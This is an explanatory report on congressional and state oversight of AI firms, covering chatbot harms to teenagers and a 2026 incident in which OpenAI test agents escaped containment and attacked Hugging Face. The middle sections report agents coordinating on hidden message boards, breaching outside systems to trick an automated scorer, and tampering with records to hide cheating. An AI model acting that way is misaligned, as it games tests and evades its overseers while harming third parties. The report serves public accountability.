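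Josh Hawley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened an inquiry the next day. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) told the company to preserve its records. He gave it until 19 September to produce every draft of the rules, along with risk reviews, incident logs and documents showing who decided to revise the rules, when and why.

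The subcommittee held its hearing on 16 September. Hawley had invited Zuckerberg to testify or send a representative, but Meta sent no one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) records testimony from three parents, all of whom had sued. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. A mother testifying as Jane Doe said Character.AI chatbots had encouraged her son to harm himself and that he was in residential treatment. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months.

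Raine asked OpenAI to either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. No one else at the hearing came as close to asking a company to reverse a specific deployment decision. OpenAI did not withdraw the model that autumn.

The hearing also made public some information that had not come out in court. Doe said Character.AI had forced her case into private arbitration based on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia said the company was withholding her son's last messages as trade secrets. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for families, said that when researchers posing as teenagers made obvious references to suicide, Meta's chatbot offered appropriate help in only about one conversation in five.

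### The document requests of 18 September

Two days later Hawley widened the inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and sent Meta a second request, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The companies had until 17 October to answer.

In his letter to Meta, Hawley (2025) asked for all safety testing on children, any research that the company had suppressed or delayed, and every case in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to block content about it. He also asked how many users were under 18 and how many hours they spent on the product, with late-night use counted separately. Another request was for the number of times someone had registered with a birth date that made them under 13 and changed it within an hour. Its reference to users "in the State" suggests that Hawley's staff had borrowed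 it from a state investigation. Good answers would have shown whether the companies' age limits worked and how much the companies knew about the harm.

It is unclear what Hawley received. *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* (Werner, 2025) reports that Meta handed over some material, including risk assessments, but missed the deadline for full compliance, and that Hawley raised the possibility of subpoenas. This account appeared on an AI-auditing firm's blog and cites no source, so it deserves some caution. None of the five companies' answers appears to be public, and there is no public sign that a subpoena followed.

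Hawley could not have issued a subpoena alone, but he had a good chance of getting the agreement he needed. Dick Durbin, the ranking member of both the subcommittee and the full committee, said at the hearing that he and Hawley were working on the problem together. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told Meta's leaders, "maybe we'll subpoena you". With that much bipartisan agreement, the failure to compel answers looks more like a choice than a lack of power.

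### What else was pressing on the companies

Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024, and other families followed. The Raines sued OpenAI in late August 2025.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal consumer-protection agency. On 11 September, five days before the hearing, it ordered OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI, Alphabet and the maker of Character.AI to explain how they assessed their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers (Feiner, *FTC orders AI companies to hand over info about chatbots’ impact*). Unlike Hawley's requests, the orders were compulsory. The FTC can also sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

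State officials had started earlier. Utah's attorney general sued Snap in June over its chatbot, and the California legislature had passed a bill requiring chatbot providers to detect suicidal thoughts in minors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical questions for Congress in examining the harm of AI chatbots* (2025). In August the Texas attorney general formally demanded information after the Reuters report, and 44 attorneys general jointly called for stronger protection of children.

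### Which pressure explains which change

Reuters deserves the credit for Meta's first change, because Meta deleted the passages on romantic conversations before Hawley wrote to it. Other senators had already written to Meta. In September 2023, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the company to keep minors away from its chatbots and asked whether it had studied their effects on young people. Two years later, Markey (2025) complained that Meta had ignored both the request and the question. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta in April 2025 about sexual conversations with minors, and Blackburn told the hearing that they had received no worthwhile reply. Reuters got a result within two weeks, probably because it had the document.

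The next change is harder to attribute. *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Meta said on 29 August it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance. It also limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity. Meta described the new guardrails as an extra precaution, though its spokesperson conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (The Decoder, 2025). In the two weeks before the announcement, Hawley had opened his inquiry, a bipartisan group of senators had written to Zuckerberg, and the attorneys general had intervened. Any of these, or the original story, could have been decisive.

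The effect of the August change is also uncertain. Torney testified that Meta's chatbot had given his researchers dangerous material on self-harm and eating disorders as recently as the night before the hearing. In October, Meta announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, starting in early 2026.

The Raines' lawsuit explains OpenAI's parental controls better than the hearing does. Raine testified that OpenAI admitted flaws in its systems on the day the family sued. On 2 September, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that within a month parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, turn off features and receive an alert if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. OpenAI said it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year. That may be true, but the lawsuit would still have been a strong reason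 to finish them quickly.

OpenAI released its parental controls on 29 September. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) credits experts, advocacy groups and policymakers, and the only policymakers it names are the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both were reviewing OpenAI's corporate restructuring at the time, which gave them unusual leverage.

The Senate has a stronger claim to have influenced what OpenAI published on the day of the hearing. That morning, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages and would train ChatGPT not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing. He wrote that safety comes before privacy and freedom for minors because they need significant protection from a new and powerful technology. A companion post added one new parental control, which blocks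 a teenager from using ChatGPT at set hours. Hawley told the hearing that Altman's post had "just coincidentally" appeared that day. The hearing probably determined when OpenAI made the announcement, but outsiders cannot tell whether it influenced the policy, particularly as the FTC had issued its order only five days earlier.

Character.AI, the smallest of the three companies, made the largest change. On 29 October it said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It cited recent news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits. The ban took effect on schedule, at least according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

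Hawley and Blumenthal announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors one day before Character.AI's announcement. The company probably did not plan such a large change overnight, although it may have known the bill was coming. It had also received Hawley's document request and, at the start of October, a letter from two other senior Republican senators.

The company had responded to litigation before. It announced measures against sexual conversations with minors the day Garcia sued in October 2024, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. But Garcia's suit then ran for a year without producing a ban. During that year more families sued, the FTC issued its orders and the Senate held its hearing, so attention from Washington may well have been decisive. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the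 ban to both lawmakers and lawsuits, and the evidence supports little beyond that.

Lawsuits and publicity also reinforced each other. Doe said that learning about Garcia had given her the courage to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, thought more companies might check users' ages in response to government probes and public outcry from the litigation.

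The senators running the inquiry did not claim that publicity was enough. Hawley said the companies would not change their ways until they had to face a jury, and Durbin said they would change if Congress "put a price on this conduct". Both were promoting bills to make suing easier, which gave them a reason to say this, but the record mostly supports them. Publicity from Congress probably affected the timing of some announcements and may have strengthened others, but it did not clearly cause any change on its own.

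Hawley's August letter asked Meta for internal records on who had changed the rules and why. Those records could settle the matter, but neither Meta nor the subcommittee appears to have published them.

### The bills that followed

The inquiry led to draft legislation. The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal announced on 28 October, would ban AI companions for minors. Durbin's AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies in federal court for harm caused by their systems. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* attributes both kinds of proposal to the congressional investigations. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held its own chatbot hearing on 18 November.

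Neither the GUARD Act nor the AI LEAD Act appears to have become law by early December 2026. Bipartisan support in the Senate had also not been enough for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. Blumenthal reminded the hearing that it had passed the Senate 91 to 3 and then stalled in the House. California acted faster, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed its chatbot bill in October 2025.

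There is a reasonable constitutional argument for leaving the matter to the companies. Farley said the First Amendment encourages private actors to choose whom they talk to and what they say. Character.AI's own age limit raises no constitutional problem, whereas the company could challenge a federal ban as a restriction on speech. But a company can reverse a voluntary policy at any time, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the company follows it. Garcia called Character.AI's promise to verify ages meaningless until the company explained how it would do so. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, said the ban left in place the design features that make users emotionally dependent, and that those features affect adults too (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

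### Why the attorneys general could go further

In December 2025 a coalition of 42 states sent a warning letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI, urging them to protect vulnerable users. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on the coalition's behalf. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena covers advertising, the ways OpenAI keeps users engaged, its handling of health data, its treatment of minors and older people, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating constructively.

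Hawley had asked OpenAI about several of the same subjects nine months earlier, but the attorneys general can act on the answers. State laws against unfair and deceptive business practices let an attorney general demand documents, sue over what they reveal, and ask a judge for financial penalties and an order to change the product. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman personally in early June, in a case that grew out of a criminal investigation connected with a shooting at Florida State University.

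A congressional committee can go to court to obtain documents, but not to punish any wrongdoing it finds in them. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court treated suing to enforce the law as the executive branch's job. A committee can publish its evidence, pass it to the Justice Department or a state, or write a bill. Each of these steps depends on someone else to act, so a company's lawyers will take it less seriously.

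The state subpoena also arrived about a week after OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A company doing so has to tell investors about an investigation of this size, so the states had given OpenAI a financial reason to resolve their concerns even before any court case. The states still have to prove that the company broke a law, while Congress can write a new law without proving that.

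### Why companies moved faster on this than on catastrophic risk

Frontier developers have given senators much less when the subject was catastrophic risk, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. After the 2023 hearing and the 2024 letters, there was no sign that OpenAI had changed a release.

The parents had lost or nearly lost children, and they had transcripts of the chatbot conversations. A senator could display a chatbot's words on a poster and ask a mother what it was like to read them. Nobody can give that kind of testimony about a disaster that has not happened. Senators also needed little technical knowledge to see what was wrong with the messages, but when they question a company about a model's biological capabilities, they must rely on tests they cannot easily judge.

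The transcripts were also evidence for lawsuits under existing law. That law was far from settled, because companies argued that a chatbot is a service rather than a product and that its output is protected speech. But Garcia testified that the court in her case had so far rejected the free-speech argument, and Character.AI had to take the possibility of damages seriously. Damages are a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe, which could cost far more than any company can pay.

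Finally, the companies gave up little by adopting these remedies. Character.AI's ban affected about 10% of its 20 million users. OpenAI added settings that parents had to switch on, and Meta retrained its chatbots to avoid a few subjects. No company had to delay a new model, which in frontier AI can mean letting a competitor take the lead. Companies sometimes accept that risk, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. But a committee that wanted such a delay would be asking for far more than Hawley's subcommittee did, and without the lawsuits that pushed the chatbot companies to act.

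## The 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Until then, members of Congress had mostly questioned frontier developers about catastrophic risks that had not materialised. After the breach, members of both parties asked OpenAI to explain what had happened. OpenAI published a long account and let outside researchers study part of the evidence, but it did not release the logs that House Democrats wanted. Sam Altman declined to testify at a Senate hearing on 30 September. By early December, there was no public sign of a congressional subpoena.

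### The breach and the disclosures that followed

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products. It ran the models as agents, which pursue a task over many steps without further instruction, and intended each one to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 of them shared information on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and no person had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never planned to release.

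Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

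Anthropic then searched its records and on 30 July disclosed three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and attacked real systems. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Irregular, the contractor whose test environments both companies had used, blamed a configuration error.

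### The requests from the House

Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking member, made the first request on 31 July, asking Altman for a briefing. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they worried that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had seemingly failed to notice in real time. They listed no specific questions, requested no documents and set no deadline. The Next Web dates the request to 3 August, perhaps because it became public that day, but the letter is dated 31 July. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave the briefing, though such briefings are usually private.

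Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for much more but had less power to insist on it. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and sits on the House Oversight Committee, but his party was in the minority. On 10 August he sent three letters. In one, he and 18 other members urged Speaker Johnson to arrange open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would also speak (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Johnson had met Altman in June and afterwards described a "light touch" framework for AI. There is no public sign that he arranged the hearings.

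Casar led the letter to OpenAI with Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. The copy that Rep. Casar's office (2026) published has 29 signatories. The office's press release, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), refers to 28 members led by Casar, who may be the twenty-ninth signatory. The signatories asked OpenAI to publish the logs and answer 23 questions, many in several parts, by 24 August.

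The members asked when the breach began, which models were involved and when OpenAI could have stopped it. They also asked whether anyone had warned the company, and how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. They asked how often in the past year a model in use inside OpenAI had exceeded its permissions, and how many of those events the company had disclosed. Their final question was what OpenAI still did not know.

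Twenty-two members signed a similar letter to Anthropic with the same deadline. They asked why Irregular had failed to notice the incidents and how a Claude model came to try, unsuccessfully, to obtain real money.

### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late and five days after it published its technical report. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the reply to 2 September, citing Casar's office, but Casar's own response, published that day, gives the date as 31 August.

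In its reply, OpenAI referred Casar to its public report, a conference presentation and investigations by outsiders. It also said it was working towards systems that could shut down a misbehaving model automatically. The AI Kill Switch Act, then before the House, would let the homeland security secretary order such a shutdown. For now, OpenAI staff respond to an alert and pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

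Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine questions OpenAI had not answered. The table shows what OpenAI had disclosed by then about each of these questions and about two he did not list.

| What the members asked | What OpenAI had disclosed by 31 August | What Casar said was missing |
|---|---|---|
| When the incident began and when OpenAI noticed | A dated timeline from 12 May to 19 July | Not on his list |
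| Which models took part | An unnamed internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Not on his list |
| The models' instructions and scoring incentives | A description | The actual text |
| How often models had reached the internet without permission | An acknowledgement of earlier activity in May and June | A count and a description |
| How often models used internally had exceeded their limits in the past year | No figure | The number, and how many cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone |
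| Reported cases of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | Nothing | A description, confirmation or denial |
| The models' classification under the Preparedness Framework | Nothing | The level, the date, who decided, and whether the required safeguards were in place |
| Whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any agency | No agency named | An answer |
| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action | A statement that it had found nothing else as severe | A direct answer, and the basis for it |
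| What the models took | Some private data and credentials | What the models kept and where it went |
| A guarantee against recurrence, and a halt to self-improving AI until guardrails exist | New safeguards | Either commitment |

OpenAI was most forthcoming about the events of July. It disclosed much less about how often its models had previously escaped control, how it had rated the danger before the breach, and whom it had told. Congress needs those answers more, because OpenAI might be able to fix a rare failure itself, while frequent escapes would greatly strengthen the case for a law requiring companies to report them.

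Casar was not a neutral reader of the reply, and a few of his questions were impossible to answer well, because no company can honestly guarantee that an incident will never recur or be certain that it has found every unauthorised action. But OpenAI must have known how it had classified its own models and whether it had called the FBI. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to a letter from state attorneys general quoted in The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Before the technical report came out, OpenAI had promised to share it with unnamed "relevant government authorities".

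The logs were the most important omission, because they would have let outsiders check the rest. Casar's response mentions no reason that OpenAI gave for withholding them, but some possible reasons are obvious. The logs probably contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and private data belonging to Hugging Face and its users. State officials were also investigating OpenAI, and its lawyers would not have wanted to publish evidence those officials could use.

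Most of these are reasons against publishing the logs, which is what Casar had asked for. A committee can accept records in confidence after the company removes passwords and technical details of the attack. If a chair had asked for the logs on those terms, OpenAI would have found it harder to refuse.

Anthropic answered by the deadline, but Casar (2026) found its reply insufficient too, saying that it withheld the logs and did not fully answer most of the questions. Anthropic did admit that the earliest of the three incidents had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. It began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It also admitted that one of its models had correctly reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had then concluded that they were simulated. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public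 products would have prevented these incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs, and gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

### The evidence OpenAI chose to share

OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had already been unusually open. It published a 37-page report on its own failure and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It admitted that one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of this activity, and testing resumed. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

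OpenAI also let in three independent evaluators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at its offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. METR thanked the company and called this an "excellent precedent". In their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they note.

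The researchers' work changed the public understanding of the breach. OpenAI (2026) first said its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. The researchers found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. The agents also tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Hiding cheating is more worrying than looking up answers, and Congress would not have learned about the attempted concealment from OpenAI's first account.

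The investigation's main weakness was its scope. The researchers studied 7 to 13 July, the period that Greenblatt (2026) said OpenAI had set. Casar gave the period as 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt, as one of the investigators, is the better source. Both periods leave out the first signs in May and the six days after 13 July, when agents penetrated further into OpenAI's own network. Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

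Congress can claim little credit for what OpenAI shared. By 29 July, two days before the Homeland Security letter, OpenAI had shut down the research model, engaged METR and Redwood, and promised a technical report. OpenAI may have been open partly because it expected questions from Washington, and the August letters may have affected what it put in the report. But there is no public evidence that the letters changed a deployment decision, and OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the day after Casar sent his list of unanswered questions.

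### The Senate letters of 9 September

By September, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The posts suggested a larger problem, and Senator Richard Blumenthal cited them in a letter to Altman on 9 September. He signed it alone and, as a Democrat in a Republican-controlled Senate, could not enforce it.

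Blumenthal asked seven questions in the letter (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026) and set a deadline of 24 September. He requested a list of every occasion on which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, why it had limited them to such a short period, and when its board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches. No reply appears to be public.

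Josh Hawley's letter had more authority behind it. He chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's subcommittee on disaster management and told Altman he was opening an investigation. News reports give different dates. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) says he wrote on a Tuesday, which would be 8 September, while ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) says the investigation began on Thursday the 10th. The file name of the letter attached to Kapko's article includes 9 September, and a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle gives the same date.

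Hawley asked 16 questions and demanded internal communications, technical records and company policies by 1 October. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after the first signs of trouble, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report and given the outside investigators too little. He also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

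The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* pointed out that the public timeline was already so detailed that the useful questions were now about decisions. Only OpenAI's internal records or the people involved could show who authorised testing to resume on 8 July, who decided what to do with the warning in late May, and what they knew. A committee could have requested transcribed interviews with the people involved.

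It is not publicly known whether OpenAI met the 1 October deadline. No answers or documents appear to have become public, though the company may have supplied some in private. No subpoena appears to have followed by early December. Hawley would have needed support from either the chair of the full committee or his ranking member, Andy Kim of New Jersey, who was dissatisfied with voluntary commitments, to issue one. As in the chatbot inquiry a year earlier, the Senate seems to have had the power to compel an answer.

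### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the day before the deadline. The five witnesses were Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another independent evaluator; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project. Nobody from OpenAI or Hugging Face testified.

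Painter knew the most about the breach. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that those on the message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had spent days hiding their cheating, and the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). But METR had relied on evidence OpenAI showed it, and the main findings had been public for a month. Painter could not tell senators why OpenAI's managers made their decisions.

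The senators spent much of their time on who should pay when an agent causes damage. Hawley said AI is a product and summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". The day before, he had announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to AI companies.

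Ohm thought existing law might reach some of these cases, through negligence and product-liability suits or the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. He considered criminal law a poorer fit, because hacking offences usually require proof of intent and their drafters had people in mind. He recommended strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that the company would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. He also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people harmed by an agent's attack could sue its developer.

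These standards differ in how much a victim must learn about a company's internal decisions. To prove recklessness, a victim must show what the developer knew and chose to disregard, which probably requires the kind of records Hawley and Casar were seeking. Under strict liability, the victim would still have to show that the agent caused the harm, but not what managers were thinking. Companies that had taken every reasonable precaution would also be liable, which could discourage useful products along with careless ones.

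The plaintiff in a lawsuit might get the records before Congress does. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California for allegedly breaking the state's computer-access law. The group wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. If the court doesn't dismiss the case, the group's lawyers could ask it to order OpenAI to hand over the logs.

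The other main argument was about China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, warned against falling behind. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Ernst said. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried that slowing down alone would put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy. Kokotajlo suggested that frontier progress in China would also slow if American developers devoted fewer resources to improving their models, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

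Gallego makes a good point about China's domestic interests, but China could control its agents strictly and still build more capable ones. The risk of falling behind is therefore a serious argument against a pause. It is a much weaker argument against making companies disclose incidents, which would take some staff time and cause them some embarrassment but need not delay a model. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about incident reporting, and Democrats on the subcommittee wanted mandatory safety standards.

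Several of the witnesses' proposals would have helped with this inquiry. Kokotajlo wanted companies to be required to disclose incident logs to third parties. Hobbhahn wanted independent evaluators to work inside companies throughout a model's development, with the same access as employees, rather than for a few days after something goes wrong.

Hobbhahn also warned that logs might become less useful. Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could no longer clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." The previous year, researchers had found that an OpenAI model's reasoning was partly unintelligible. The METR and Redwood investigation relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning, so future investigators may find it harder to work out why a model did something, even with complete records.

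Gaudette returned to the likely victims. He said an attacker using AI had tried to get into the control systems of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

### Altman's absence, in Washington and Canberra

Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation to the hearing. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

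Hawley gave Altman five days' notice, which is short for a chief executive, and could have invited him earlier. But the notice does not explain why OpenAI sent nobody else or why Altman did not publicly offer another date. The private meetings were a poor substitute because, like the closed AI forums of 2023, they left no public record of the answers.

On 29 September, President Trump and Speaker Johnson met privately with AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Kim told the hearing that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. Hawley objected to the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law and said they wanted to write their own regulations.

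Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also missed an Australian Senate hearing in Canberra on 1 October. A committee led by the Greens was investigating how AI and data centres affected Australian communities, industries, water and energy. It had asked both men to appear after an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal in June for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The committee's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, said, "This can't all be done behind closed doors", according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026).

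Both companies again cited short notice. Anthropic asked for another date, according to a person familiar with the matter, and said it would send executives from the United States and Australia. OpenAI arranged to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. That committee was studying AI more broadly, including jobs and national security, and had not asked either chief executive to appear.

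Sending Kwon was a concession, since he was senior enough to answer difficult questions, but OpenAI still chose both the witness and the forum. The Australian committee had little chance of compelling an executive who stayed in California. Hawley's committee did not have that problem, so Altman's absence from Washington is better evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the possibility of a subpoena.

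### Where Congress got its facts

Congress itself had discovered almost none of the facts in the letters. The Next Web exaggerated slightly when it wrote in August that every fact Congress was asking about had come from a blog post by the company responsible. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI did, and Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions in its own tests. Reuters reported the allegations about disconnected monitoring, and outside researchers found the posts on the German website.

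In footnotes, Casar and his colleagues cited announcements by OpenAI and Hugging Face along with news reports. They asked about "a few accounts" because OpenAI had used that phrase in an update. Hawley's accusation of recklessness depended largely on OpenAI's admission that it had seen warning signs in May.

Congressional committees often start from public reports, and they cannot ask about an incident that nobody has disclosed. Anthropic did not know about its April incident until it went looking in July, after OpenAI's announcement. If Hugging Face had failed to notice the intruders, or had kept quiet about them, Congress might have learned of the incidents much later or not at all. Kim said at the hearing that many incidents involving agents may never become public.

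Relying on voluntary disclosure also penalises companies for being candid. OpenAI's detailed timeline gave Hawley his best evidence against the company, and a vaguer report would have given him less. Companies still have some reasons to be open, since employees talk to reporters and outsiders can find traces of an agent's activity. These reasons are much weaker when a model misbehaves only on its developer's own computers than when it attacks someone else.

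A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent. In September OpenAI asked Congress to require written notice when a model circumvents security controls. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, although it is unsettled whether this rule covers a research model never put on the market.

State officials instead tried to compel OpenAI to disclose information. In early August 15 state attorneys general (2026) asked the company to preserve its records, citing "facts already in the public record". On 20 August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena under the state's consumer-protection law, with a deadline of 14 September. It demanded material on any unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no time limit, and the names of everyone who had raised safety concerns about testing. OpenAI could dispute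 the subpoena's breadth, particularly as none of the requests mentions Alabama consumers. But the subpoena required OpenAI to search for incidents unknown outside the company, and no congressional committee is publicly known to have required such a search.

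## Two releases under congressional scrutiny: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

The letters about Hugging Face asked OpenAI to explain something that had already happened, but Congress had some warning about two other models in 2026. Anthropic announced in April that it would not put Claude Mythos on general release because the model was so good at hacking. In early August, nearly four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model might reach its most serious risk category for hacking. In both cases the company decided who would get access, and there is no public evidence that a committee changed the decision. If Congress influenced any of these companies' decisions, it was most likely OpenAI's decision in late September not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

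### Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

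Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were meant to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available, but it hoped to release similarly capable models widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards on a less risky model first.

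The publicly known congressional briefings came after this choice. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, the two companies gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. OpenAI, which had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber, said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly, so an earlier conversation about Mythos is possible. But many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April, and the limits on access were settled by the time of the April briefings.

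Committees had little reason to object to those limits, since Anthropic had been cautious. They might have wanted to influence its next decision. On 9 June, according to the unofficial website mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passed high-risk requests, such as ones about hacking or biology, to a different Claude model.

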